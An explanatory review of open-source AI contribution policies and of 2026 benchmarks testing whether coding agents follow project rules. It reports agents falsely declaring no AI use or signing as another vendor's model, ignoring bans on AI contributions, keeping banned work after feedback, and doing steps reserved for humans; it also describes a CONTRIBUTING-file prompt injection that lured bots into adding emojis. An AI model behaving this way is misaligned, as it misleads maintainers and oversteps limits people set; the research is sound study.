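The main reason projects give for prohibiting AI is the burden of review. Writing a plausible patch used to take effort, which limited the number of bad ones and was a sign that the author was serious. AI removes most of that effort, but reviewing a patch takes as much work as before. A related complaint is about quality, because generated code can look finished when it isn't. Yang and colleagues report that maintainers of Metasploit, a security testing tool, described AI-assisted submissions that looked neat but "did nothing it said it did".

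Projects that ban AI and projects that allow it with conditions both worry about quality and the burden of review, so these concerns don't explain why their rules differ. The two groups differ more on copyright. A model may reproduce code from its training data whose licence doesn't allow the project to use it, and the contributor may have no way of knowing. Over half of the projects that ban AI raise this problem, compared with about a quarter of those that set conditions. Projects that set conditions usually make the contributor responsible for it.

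Accountability means that someone can explain the change, revise it and answer for it later. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a code checker, don't want review to become "effectively babysitting someone's Claude instance". Some projects want to deal with people. For example, the monitoring project Jaeger tells contributors that "Code review is a discussion between people, not bots".

These reasons also explain why NumPy, SciPy, Matplotlib and several other projects permit disclosed AI code but forbid AI-written issue descriptions. Maintainers can test code, but an invented bug looks just like a real one until someone has spent time trying to reproduce it.

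### The case for a ban and the case for permission

Zig's maintainers give a reason for banning AI contributions that would hold even if the code were good. They see reviewing a first pull request as an investment in a person who may become a trusted contributor. If an AI wrote the work, they argue, reviewing it "does nothing to help them add new, confident, trustworthy contributors". XScreenSaver's developer, who maintains a collection of screen savers, is more curt: "If you didn't bother writing it, I'm not going to bother reading it."

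Other projects ban AI contributions for legal or ethical reasons. QEMU, which emulates computer hardware, declines AI-generated code because "the copyright and license status of the output is ill-defined". The phone operating system postmarketOS objects to the exploitation of data workers, the use of source material without consent, and AI's energy and water use.

Projects that permit AI argue against regulating which tools contributors use. The maintainers of Oh My Zsh, a set of extensions for the command line, write: "We're not interested in policing tooling. We're interested in accountability." On this view, a bad patch is bad whether a person or an agent wrote it, and a careful developer should be free to use an agent as they would a text editor. The maintainers of Vector, a tool for handling system logs, use AI themselves and encourage contributors to do so. Scientific Python adds that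 a contributor may be relying on AI because of a language barrier or a disability.

The argument for allowing AI contributions responds well to worries about quality, and it gets stronger as models improve. But Zig's maintainers want to train people, and better AI code wouldn't help them do that. Better code wouldn't settle postmarketOS's objections either. Robles and German sorted the 42 prohibiting projects by main motive and found that 18 put quality first, 16 cited legal uncertainty and 8 objected on ethical grounds. They expect the ethical bans to be the least likely to change as the technology changes.

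### Limits that don't rely on goodwill

A written rule works only if contributors read and respect it. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared the AI policies of six major open-source organisations and found that none protected maintainers from extra work, which is what projects that prohibit AI contributions complain about most. Individual projects do more to discourage poor contributions. Hora and colleagues counted 188 countermeasures, of which 91 were warnings that maintainers would close poor pull requests with little or no review, and 39 were threats to ban or block users. But maintainers still have to look at a pull request to see that it is poor.

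GitHub has therefore given maintainers ways to block or limit pull requests. Since February 2026, a project can turn them off or accept them only from collaborators, who can change the code directly (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). In June, GitHub added a cap on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in a repository at once. Drafts don't count toward the cap, and maintainers can exempt people they trust (GitHub, *Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). GitHub also announced a setting that lets only collaborators open issues (GitHub, *Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026).

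These changes respond to a growing number of pull requests, many of them first drafted by agents. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the share drafted first by an agent rose from 17 percent in March 2026 to over 40 percent in September.

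Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit, so the cap restrains even an operator who never read the contribution guide. But the cap applies to each repository separately. GitHub acknowledges that it does not stop someone from opening pull requests across hundreds of repositories, and was still exploring a remedy when it described the feature. An agent like MJ Rathbun, which went looking for projects to fix, could submit one pull request to each and never reach a limit. Chiang reports that since October, maintainers have also been able to automatically exempt accounts that reach a certain age or have enough merged pull requests. Earlier merged work is some evidence of reliability, but an account's age is much weaker evidence because an agent's account gets older too.

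The curl project, which develops a network transfer tool, removed the financial incentive to submit vulnerability reports by ending its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. The bounty had paid for valid reports since April 2019, with 87 vulnerabilities confirmed and more than $100,000 paid out. In earlier years, over 15 percent of reports described real vulnerabilities. From 2025 the figure was below 5 percent, which curl's author attributes to AI slop. People can still report vulnerabilities, but without payment.

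Yet curl kept accepting pull requests. Nobody needs to spend time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated checks. Security reports have no comparable check, so a person had to investigate each one.

Some projects have stopped taking outside pull requests. The drawing library tldraw closes them automatically and called this "a temporary policy until GitHub provides better tools for managing contributions". GitHub has since provided several, but *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) still listed tldraw in September as refusing them. Flue, a framework for building agents, turns outside pull requests about bugs into issues and those proposing features into discussions. PocketBase, a small database server, disabled outside pull requests because of "recent LLM spam" and suggests that people open an issue with a link to their own copy of the code.

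The maintainers of Flue and tldraw don't object to AI-written code, but they prefer to run their own agents, MacManus reports. Vercel also runs its own agents on its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. Four weeks after the company set up a team of agents, they were writing 25 to 35 percent of the project's merged pull requests. One of its engineers explained that maintainers learn to trust an agent configuration with a record of successful fixes, but have no such record for a stranger's agent. Even a good fix from an outside agent is of little use to these projects, because the maintainers can generate the same one themselves. A clear report of a bug they hadn't noticed would be more useful.

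### Rules that contradict each other

Projects that accept AI contributions have different rules for disclosing AI use, and no single method satisfies all of them. Nextcloud, a file-sharing platform, requires a declaration in the pull request description and an "Assisted-by" trailer (a labelled line at the end of the commit message) on every commit with AI-assisted content. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, forbids AI trailers and wants the disclosure in the pull request description, according to Scientific Python.

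Coding agents are likely to break some projects' attribution rules because their harnesses commonly add a "Co-authored-by" trailer naming the agent by default. RustPython, a version of Python written in Rust, forbids that trailer for AI and asks for "Assisted-by" with the agent's name and model version. The Requests project tells contributors to remove any AI co-author tags.

Memorising each project's rule won't solve this either, because rules change. Hora and colleagues report that the Linux kernel recently stopped asking contributors to name the model they used, in order to "avoid free advertising to proprietary software companies". An agent working from an older copy of the kernel's policy would still name the model.

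## Do coding agents find and follow written rules?

An agent therefore has to read a project's current rules before it submits anything. Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents read and follow these rules. SWE-CC, by Dang and colleagues, covers all kinds of written rules, including those for docstrings and commit messages. RepoComplianceBench, by Yang and colleagues, covers only projects' written rules for AI contributions.

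### How SWE-CC turns documentation into checks

SWE-CC builds on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from twelve Python projects. SWE-bench scores an agent by running the project's tests on its patch. Dang and colleagues added a second score for how well the agent followed the project's written rules while working on the task.

The model Claude Opus 5 collected the rules by reading each project's developer documentation, along with files that the documentation doesn't link to, such as pull request templates and agent instruction files. It split each passage into single obligations, which gave 1,759 rules. Of these, 770 were excluded, mostly because a run leaves no evidence of whether they were followed, they are a matter of taste, or they repeat another rule. Another 166 were excluded because they were recommendations rather than requirements. Each of the remaining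 823 became a checker, a short program that reads the record of a run and returns a verdict on whether the agent followed the rule.

One of the simplest rules comes from the documentation of SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, and applies to commit messages: "Keep the first line 71 characters or less". The checker's precondition selects whatever the rule applies to, here every commit the agent made, and its post-condition checks that the first line of each is within the limit. If the agent made no commits, the checker returns "inapplicable", so the agent gets no credit for a rule it never had to follow. Django has almost the same rule, with a limit of 72 characters, but its documentation allows exceptions, so Dang and colleagues treated it as a recommendation and gave it no checker.

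Most rules are harder to check than line length, and 529 of the 823 checkers (64 percent) only approximate their rule. Django's commit messages, for example, should be in the past tense, so its checker looks for a leading verb that ends in "-ed" or appears in a list of 118 irregular forms. This checker matched a reader's judgment on 99.6 percent of 3,661 commits. Other checkers are cruder. An agent that marks part of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, as deprecated should also add it to a reference list. The checker confirms that the agent edited the list but not that it added the right name.

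Two software engineers audited 150 of the checkers. They accepted 87.2 percent, weighted by the size of each project's rule set, so roughly one checker in eight is probably faulty, most often because it applies the rule too widely. The approximate checkers had little effect on the results. When Dang and colleagues kept only the 294 exact checkers, compliance rates changed by at most 4.7 percentage points.

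### How many rules agents broke

SWE-CC reports two rates for each agent:

- Triggering rate = rules triggered ÷ all the project's checkable rules.
- Compliance rate = rules passed ÷ rules triggered, leaving out any that got no verdict.

The first rate is included because an agent can score higher on the second by doing less. In an example from Dang and colleagues, a one-line commit with no pull request text triggers six rules and passes all six, scoring 100 percent. A fuller submission with a description and a release note triggers 24 rules and passes 23, scoring 96 percent, although most maintainers would prefer it.

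The experiment paired four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) with two harnesses, OpenHands and the more basic mini-SWE-agent. Each pair attempted all 500 tasks twice, for 8,000 runs. The first time, the researchers put the web address of the project's guidelines in the prompt and told the agent to read them before starting. The second time, they put the extracted rules in a file on the agent's machine and told it to read the file. Both times, the agent had to make a commit and write a pull request description, and the researchers told it in the prompt that the description would exist only as text.

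When agents had only the address, they broke 43.1 percent of the rules that applied. When a file supplied the rules, they broke about 34 percent. They fixed about the same share of the bugs either way. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the best model at both fixing bugs and following rules. With only the address, it fixed 94.4 percent of the bugs on OpenHands but still broke more than a third of the applicable rules.

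Dang and colleagues also report a lower figure for runs that fixed the bug, in which agents broke an average of 7.7 of 22.6 triggered rules, or 34.1 percent. Most of the difference comes from the denominator, so it is weak evidence that agents that write working code are much better at following rules. About 17 percent of triggered rules got no verdict, often because checking them would have required running the project's tests. The 34.1 percent figure includes those rules in the total, which treats them as obeyed. Without them, the rate would be about 41 percent, or 7.7 of roughly 19 rules.

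Compliance varied a lot by type of rule. These are the results on OpenHands:

| Type of rule | Rules | Given the address | Given the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 163 | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Specialised changes | 107 | 72.8% | 69.3% |
| Tests | 160 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Git and commits | 40 | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Documentation | 224 | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Code quality | 35 | 41.5% | 54.4% |
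| Pull request and release details | 57 | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI contributions | 37 | 20.6% | 30.7% |

Agents did well on style whether or not they had the rules, probably because much of it is ordinary Python practice that the models learned in training. Commit conventions are more arbitrary, so agents need the written rules, and supplying them raised compliance by 27 points.

Agents complied least with the rules on AI contributions in both settings. These are only 37 of the 823 rules, but they apply to almost every run. A rough calculation from the category figures suggests that they account for nearly 40 percent of all violations when agents had only the address. Without them, agents would have broken about a third of the rules instead of 43 percent.

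An agent working alone could not have avoided some of these violations. Eighteen checkers, most of them for AI rules, require something from a human, such as a certification that a person has read and understood the change. But agents also left out disclosures they could have made themselves. OpenHands tells every agent to disclose AI authorship in anything it posts to an outside service, including pull request descriptions. An agent might have ignored that instruction because the prompt said nothing would be posted.

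SWE-CC is also limited to bug fixes in a few old, famous projects, and 46 percent of its tasks come from Django. Of its 823 rules, 304 never applied in any run, because fixing a bug rarely involves steps such as retiring a public function. The bugs are several years old, but the rules come from each project's latest documentation, so an agent that carefully copied the conventions of the surrounding code could break a rule that the project added later.

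### How RepoComplianceBench tests AI rules

Yang and colleagues avoided that mismatch by using only issues where the exact text of the rule was in the repository before anyone fixed the bug. They hand-coded 455 provisions from the AI policies of 102 communities and sorted them into the four types that projects commonly use: refuse, disclose, verify and hand off to a human. They then scanned about 16,200 recently closed issues for simple, self-contained bugs. The final set has 106 issues from 49 repositories, and each tests a single rule.

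The agents were OpenCode running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, Codex running GPT-5.5, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each worked under up to four conditions:

1. Unaided: the agent gets the repository as it is and a request to fix the issue.
2. Reminder: one added sentence in AGENTS.md says that AI-assisted contributions must comply with the repository's AI policy.
3. Quote: AGENTS.md contains the rule itself, word for word.
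4. Feedback: after an unaided run that broke the rule, the agent receives one message that names the clause and asks it to correct its submission.

A program first checked simple facts, such as whether the agent had produced anything. A language model then judged compliance from the agent's trajectory and had to cite evidence for every answer. Partial compliance counted as failure. A run counted as a refusal only if the agent said it was declining because of the project's policy. GPT-5.3-Codex ended 19 runs without a contribution, but none counted as a refusal because in each one it had either failed to solve the task or abandoned it.

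### Agents seldom look for the rules

In the unaided runs, agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 12 of 347 cases (3.5 percent). This excludes issues where the rule was in a file that loads automatically. In 242 of the 248 violations in these runs, the agent never opened the policy. So most of the agents that broke a rule didn't know it was there.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to how the agents work. An agent starts with a repository and an issue, and its goal is a working fix. It has to read the code and usually the tests to write that fix, but it can finish without opening the contribution guide.

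Agents often fail to read an online contribution guide even when told to. In SWE-CC, the prompt included that instruction in bold, with the guide's address, but agents tried to fetch a guideline page in only 28.9 percent of those runs and obtained any of its rules in 12.6 percent. Some attempts failed because the harness cut off long output, and others because the agent mishandled unusual characters in the page. GPT-5.6 Luna on OpenHands tried in 75.6 percent of runs, while Kimi K2.5 tried in 3.6 percent. When almost the same instruction pointed to a file on the agent's own machine, agents opened it in 91.6 percent of runs. These agents open local files at nearly every step, whereas fetching a web page is outside their usual routine.

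Some maintainers had reached the same conclusion without a benchmark. In May 2026, a developer closed a proposal to add a section on language models to the contribution guide of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin software. One of the reasons given in the discussion, *doc* (2026), was that "the llm bots don't read this file anyway". GitHub reports that AutoGPT's maintainers wrote better guidelines and a wiki, but neither made a difference. They then moved the instructions into files that agents load automatically and warned agents that they would close any pull request that ignored the template. Agents began to follow the template before the maintainers had turned on the tool that would close those pull requests. This is one project's account, without figures, but it fits the SWE-CC result.

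In one counterexample, many agents followed an instruction in the contribution guide of awesome-mcp-servers, a popular list of tools that AI models can connect to. Glama's *Open Source Has a Bot Problem* (2026) reports that the project's maintainer had noticed pull requests rise from a handful a day to 20, 50 or more. The guide, *Contributing to Awesome MCP Servers*, now offers automated agents a faster merge if they add three robot emojis to the title of their pull request. A Korean summary of the experiment, *CONTRIBUTING.md에 Prompt Injection을 심었더니 PR의 50%가 봇이었다*, reports that 21 of the 40 pull requests in the first 24 hours had the emojis. The maintainer suspected that about eight of the others also came from bots, which would mean that around 70 percent of the agents followed the instruction.

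That is far from 3.5 percent, but the task was different. Someone adding an entry to a list needs the guide to learn what an entry should look like, and many of the operators may have told their agents to follow it. The note also offered a reward that a human could claim. The 3.5 percent figure is better evidence of how an agent behaves when it is given a bug to fix and no other instructions.

### Rules that add a step

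The table gives RepoComplianceBench results as counts. The feedback rows show how many of the runs that received a feedback message then complied.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose, unaided | 7 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Disclose, rule quoted | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Disclose, after feedback | 17 of 23 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
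| Verify, unaided | 14 of 26 | 1 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| Verify, rule quoted | 12 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| Verify, after feedback | 13 of 14 | 27 of 27 | 2 of 2 | 16 of 19 |
| Refuse, unaided | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refuse, rule quoted | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refuse, after feedback | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Hand off, unaided | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
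| Hand off, after feedback | 3 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

Among the rules that add a step, quoting the disclosure rule was enough to improve compliance by three of the four agents. For the verification rule, only feedback helped. Quoting it had no effect, although the paper's abstract lists quotes among the things that helped. GPT-5.3-Codex ran a required check in one of 25 unaided runs and in all 27 runs where a message pointed out the omission, so it was evidently able to run the checks all along.

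GPT-5.5 ran the checks in 23 of 25 unaided runs. Agents almost never read the projects' rules, so GPT-5.5 probably ran the checks out of habit rather than to follow the rules. These projects happen to ask for tests, but the habit wouldn't help with a rule that the agent couldn't guess.

Both benchmarks used models that their developers have since surpassed. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in November, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers appended a single rule to the project's agent instruction file, so the agent didn't have to look for it. The rule required a short marker comment under the first line of each new or modified Python function. They worded it in four ways: a direct instruction, an instruction with a reason, a condition ("If you add or modify a Python function...") and a prohibition ("Never add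 or modify a Python function without..."). A session counted as compliant only if every function the agent added or changed had the comment.

| Model | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

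Even Claude Opus 5 failed to follow a trivial rule in more than a fifth of sessions, although the file containing the rule loads automatically. The two lowest-scoring models, both open-weight, almost always failed, possibly in part because they ran on a different harness.

The conditional wording did worse than the direct wording for every model, although the difference for Qwen3-Coder-Next was too small to be meaningful. Many projects write their AI rules as conditions, such as the "significant portion" threshold that Hora and colleagues found. An agent has to interpret such a condition to decide whether the rule applies. However, Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence per style, so the specific wording may have mattered as much as the style.

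In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared 6,541 real agent-written commits in 268 repositories with the repositories' agent instruction files, using generated scripts to check one instruction at a time. They could test 2,053 instructions against at least one commit. Average compliance was 59.8 percent, but agents followed 54.4 percent of these instructions every time and 37.3 percent never.

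Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could only score 0 or 100 percent. But it remained when Voria and colleagues looked only at instructions with at least five commits. A maintainer who sees an agent obey several rules therefore can't assume it will obey the next one. Instructions about the development process, such as how to format commits or name branches, averaged 34 percent, but there were only 50 of them. In a manual check, about three in ten of the scripts didn't correctly test their instruction.

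### Disclosures that are false

Agents sometimes gave false information in required disclosures. In RepoComplianceBench, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro signed some pull requests as "Claude" or "Claude Code (claude-opus)", which are another company's products. Yang and colleagues knew which model had done the work, so they counted these disclosures as violations. A check that looked only for a disclosure would have passed them. Wrong names were the main reason feedback fixed only 11 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 25 failures to disclose.

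In other runs, the agent ticked a box in the pull request template declaring that no AI had been used. This is worse than naming the wrong vendor, such as crediting Claude for another model's work, because the maintainer doesn't know to review the pull request as AI work and may give it less scrutiny than the project intended.

Yang and colleagues call the false signatures impersonation, but the runs don't show intent to deceive. A model often has no reliable information about which model it is. Public code contains many commits with Claude's signature, so a model asked for a disclosure may produce that signature because it is the most familiar. Likewise, an agent may tick every box in a template because that is how a finished pull request looks.

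The wrong model names should be easy to prevent, because the harness can insert the name of the model it is running. It would still need to put the name in the place the project specifies, and the agent could still tick the wrong box.

### Rules that ask the agent to stop

No unaided agent obeyed a rule that required it to refuse work or hand it off to a human. Agents fixed bugs and prepared pull requests for projects that ban AI contributions. When a rule reserved a step for a human, such as writing the fix or opening the pull request, the agents did that step themselves.

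The abstract goes further and says that agents never refused under any condition, but the paper's results table contradicts this. GPT-5.5 refused in one of 30 runs after the general reminder and in three of 30 when AGENTS.md quoted the ban. After feedback, Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its contribution in seven of 30 runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in four of 27 and GPT-5.3-Codex in two of 30. The text also says that handoff stayed at 0 percent in every condition, but the table gives no estimate for the reminder or the quote, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro handed over in three of nine runs after feedback. So "never" is accurate only for the unaided runs. Tsuchida and colleagues already repeat the stronger version, citing the benchmark as showing that supplying the exact rule didn't improve refusal.

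The samples are also small. Yang and colleagues calculate that zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 11.6 percent, and zero handoffs in nine runs with a true handoff rate as high as 33.6 percent. The broad result is still clear, because agents kept the banned contribution in about nine out of ten runs even after they received a message about the ban.

The further claim that stronger models are more stubborn has much weaker support. It rests on a comparison of two models in the same harness. GPT-5.5 never withdrew in 30 runs, while the less capable GPT-5.3-Codex withdrew twice. If the two models were equally stubborn, chance would produce a gap that large about half the time. GPT-5.5 was also the only model to refuse at the outset.

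### Why don't agents stop?

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that agents are trained to finish tasks and never rewarded for stopping, and that this makes them quick to extend their work, for example by running more tests, but reluctant to undo it. Their experiment didn't examine or vary training.

The results fit only part of this explanation. Agents refused in 3 of 116 runs when AGENTS.md quoted the ban from the beginning, but withdrew a completed contribution after feedback in 13 of 117. If the difficulty were mainly in giving up finished work, we would expect more refusals before the work began. The comparison isn't fair, since a message about a specific violation is much harder to overlook than a line in a file. But it suggests that how the agent learns about the ban matters at least as much as whether it has already done the work.

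Agents may also be putting their operator's request above the project's ban. The operator asked for a fix, and the ban was text in a repository that belongs to somebody else. Developers have good reason to train agents not to obey everything they read in files, since an attacker can plant instructions there. This would explain why quoting the ban had so little effect. It explains the feedback results less well, because there agents received a message in the session itself that their contribution was banned, and most kept it anyway.

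The wording of a rule may also affect whether agents follow it. Claude Sonnet 5 added the marker comment in 71.6 percent of sessions when Tsuchida and colleagues told it to add one, but in 17.3 percent when they told it never to leave one out, which requires the same action. Bans on AI contributions are usually worded as prohibitions too, so some of the failures could come from how models handle prohibitions in general. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear difference between the two wordings, so newer and stronger models may have less trouble with prohibitions.

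The agents also may not yet have done what the projects forbid. RepoComplianceBench ran in a sandbox disconnected from the original repository. The agent made commits on a local copy and wrote a description, which Yang and colleagues treated as equivalent to submitting, but some projects might not. One policy on Google's Chromium code server, *AI usage* (2026), defines a contribution as "any externally-observable interaction with a project". By that definition, a patch on the operator's own machine isn't a contribution. An operator might want the fix for a private copy even if the project would never accept it.

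This reading is most convincing where the rule only restricts who may submit. If a project requires a human to open the pull request, an agent that prepares everything and leaves the submission to its operator has arguably complied. The reading is less convincing where a project requires a human to write the fix, or where the agent has filled in the project's pull request template, which has no use in a private copy. It also can't excuse the unaided runs, because an agent that never opened the policy couldn't have decided that a local patch was allowed. And it doesn't explain why agents kept their work after they were asked in a message to withdraw it.

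Under this reading, the agent should write the patch, tell the operator that the project bans AI contributions, and not submit it. The benchmark would count that as a violation, since only an explicit refusal passes. A fairer test would give the agent a working way to submit the patch, then record whether the agent submitted it and whether it warned the operator first.

Tsuchida and colleagues' results for newer models don't help to choose between these explanations. Even the version of their rule that begins with "never" only requires the agent to add a comment, so the results can't show whether Claude Opus 5 would stop if a project's rules required it. Yang and colleagues advise projects that are serious about a ban to enforce it outside the agent, with a check that blocks the merge or a bot that closes AI-authored pull requests. Supplying rules more effectively, as He and colleagues try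 to do with a system called RepoNorm, is more likely to work for rules that add a step than for bans.

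## How can an agent be given norms that are scattered or unwritten?

Before giving an agent a project's rules, someone has to find out what they are. The contribution guide is the obvious source, but guides leave things out, go out of date and sometimes describe a process that the project's own developers don't follow.

### When the guide and the practice disagree

*Do as I Do, Not as I Say* compared the contribution guides of 53 very active GitHub projects with four weeks of their activity and reported that about 68 percent of the projects diverged significantly from their written process. The largest gap was in the use of pull requests. About two-thirds of the projects described contributing as opening a pull request, but in 52 of the 53, developers also committed directly to the main branch with no linked pull request. These direct commits made up 93 percent of the total on average.

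Only people with write access can commit directly, so an agent would be wrong to treat practice as the real norm and skip the pull request. The researchers assumed that a guide applies to both core developers and outsiders, but they acknowledge that this isn't always true. The 93 percent is probably also too high, because they matched commits to pull requests through references that developers had written. A reviewed commit without one would count as direct.

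Pull requests from other outsiders are a better comparison. Suppose the guide asks for a changelog entry, but the last twenty pull requests that maintainers merged from outsiders had none. The rule has probably lapsed, but an entry takes only one line and a maintainer can easily delete it, so the agent should still add one. If following the guide would take a lot of work, or is impossible because a tool it names no longer exists, the agent should ask the maintainers or explain in the pull request description why it didn't follow the guide.

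Some disagreements are factual errors. The guide for A-Frame, a framework for virtual reality on the web, recommends issues labeled "help wanted (hard)", but the project has no such label. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* describes a program that checks such claims against the repository. The program found 1,537 passages with checkable claims in the documentation of 94 projects and flagged 37 as false. It covers only eight types of claim, such as file paths, labels and software versions, so 37 is a minimum.

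Conflicts over conventions are harder to settle. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the agent instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another, such as print statements in the file and a logging library in the code. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices, even when they noticed the conflict. After Xu and Wu added one sentence to the operator's own instruction file giving the existing code precedence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and the share of tests passed from 89.4 to 100 percent.

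That sentence worked because the researchers had made the file the outdated source. In a real project, the file may be newer than the code. Maintainers who have just decided to replace print statements with logging will write the rule first and convert the old code over the following months. An agent that always followed the code would spread the habit they are trying to end. The commit history can often settle which to follow, since it shows whether the rule or the code changed last.

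### How RepoNorm collects norms

He and colleagues built RepoNorm to do this work before an agent starts on any task. It records each norm as

n = (r, s, c, e)

where the letters stand for rule, scope, condition and exception. The process has five steps:

1. Extraction from documents. A program locates the project's guides, configuration files and automated workflows. A language model pulls out candidate norms with the passages that support them. The program checks that each quotation is real, and a second model call checks that it supports the scope and condition as well as the rule.
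2. Inference from code. A model reads functions and classes, notes what they do, and proposes conventions that several of them seem to share.
3. Search for counterexamples. RepoNorm lists all the code that a proposed convention should cover and inspects either all of it or a sample. It can narrow the convention once and check again.
4. Use of Git history. If a specific question about a candidate remains, RepoNorm searches past commits for an answer. History can't establish or refute a norm by itself, because the current code has to support the decision.
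5. Delivery. The accepted norms go into a folder of text files, organised by the part of the project they apply to. An agent about to edit a file can look up the norms for it, along with the evidence for each.

Each norm also has a strength label of "required", "recommended" or "observed". "Observed" is for habits that appear in the code but in no document. When evidence is incomplete, RepoNorm sets the candidate norm aside for review and leaves it out of the default folder.

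### The Jinja example

He and colleagues illustrate the inference steps with Jinja's filters, functions that transform a value inside a template. The filter `first` returns the first item of a list, and `random` returns a random one. If the list is empty, both return a special "undefined" value, and a setting controls how that value behaves.

From these two, RepoNorm proposes the hypothesis that any filter reducing a sequence to a single value returns the undefined value when the sequence is empty. It then lists and inspects the functions in the file that contains the filters. The filters `last`, `min` and `max` also fit the hypothesis, but `min` and `max` share a helper function, so they don't count as independent evidence.

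Two filters don't fit. For an empty list, `sum` returns its starting value, normally zero, and `join` returns an empty piece of text. Neither is a bug, since the total of no numbers is zero. The hypothesis was too broad, so RepoNorm narrows it to filters that select an item from their input. In the notation above, the norm becomes:

- r: return the configured undefined value
- s: `src/jinja2/filters.py`
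- c: the filter selects an item from its input, and the input is empty
- e: none

Git history adds some support. Jinja's developers kept the undefined value for empty input when they moved the asynchronous versions of these filters, which can wait for data to arrive, into the same file as the ordinary ones.

If an agent adds a filter that picks the longest word in a list, the norm applies, so the filter should return the undefined value when the list is empty. The norm would not apply to a filter that multiplies all the numbers in a list, although the first hypothesis would have covered both filters.

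### Did it help?

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on RepoNormBench, a benchmark they built with 121 tasks from six fairly small Python projects, each asking for one feature. It has 160 reference norms, written without looking at RepoNorm's output, and about eight apply to each task on average. Three inexpensive models each attempted every task once with no added guidance, once with documentation from a tool called CodeWiki, and once with RepoNorm's folder.

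The compliance rate for each task is the number of norms passed divided by the number passed or failed. The reported figure is the average of these rates over all tasks. "Contribution norms" cover tests, documentation, changelogs, comments about changes, style and type annotations. "Behavioural norms" cover what the code does, including its compatibility with older versions.

| Measure and guidance | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
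|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution norms, none | 33.8% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Contribution norms, CodeWiki | 34.8% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| Contribution norms, RepoNorm | 49.2% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| Behavioural norms, none | 96.5% | 94.8% | 87.6% |
| Behavioural norms, RepoNorm | 96.0% | 93.8% | 90.3% |
| Passed all functional tests, none | 59.5% | 44.6% | 30.6% |
| Passed all functional tests, RepoNorm | 68.6% | 52.1% | 36.4% |
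| Passed every test and norm check, none | 3.3% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Passed every test and norm check, RepoNorm | 8.3% | 5.0% | 1.7% |

RepoNorm clearly improved compliance with contribution norms, by 8 to 15 percentage points. General documentation didn't, so extra reading alone doesn't explain the improvement. RepoNorm made no clear difference to compliance with behavioural norms, most of which the agents followed without help.

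Very few contributions were free of faults in any condition. With DeepSeek, the number of tasks that passed every functional and norm check rose from 4 to 10 out of 121. That difference would be statistically significant on its own (p = 0.031), but not after correction for the twelve comparisons He and colleagues made (p = 0.375), so chance could easily explain it. The gains in functional success weren't significant either.

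The experiment doesn't test the parts of RepoNorm separately. The gains were in changelogs, tests and similar duties, which projects often write down, while agents already respected most of the behaviour they could see in the code. Much of the benefit may therefore come from extracting norms from documents, and less from the more elaborate inference from code. Testing RepoNorm without the inference steps would show whether this is right.

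### What a wrong norm could cost

He and colleagues had a model check 300 of the accepted norms, and it judged 86 percent correct. In a smaller sample, its verdict matched the shared verdict of two human reviewers about nine times in ten. A folder holds about 140 norms on average, so roughly 20 contain an error. Some of those 20 would still give sound advice, because a single wrong field was enough for an entry to be counted as wrong.

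A wrong norm can do more harm than a missing one, because it can damage a contribution that would otherwise have been fine. If RepoNorm had kept its first hypothesis about Jinja, an agent would have written the multiplication filter to return the undefined value where users would expect 1. The agent could also have cited real source code to justify this, and a maintainer would have had to work out why the citation didn't apply. Because every later task uses the same folder, the mistake could recur in each pull request.

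This is a good reason for RepoNorm's caution, but that caution leaves out many norms. The default folder fully covered only 35 of the 160 reference norms and at least partly covered 63. When an automated reviewer admitted more candidates, full coverage rose to 84 norms, but precision fell to 75 percent and the average folder grew to about 450 entries, of which around 110 would contain an error.

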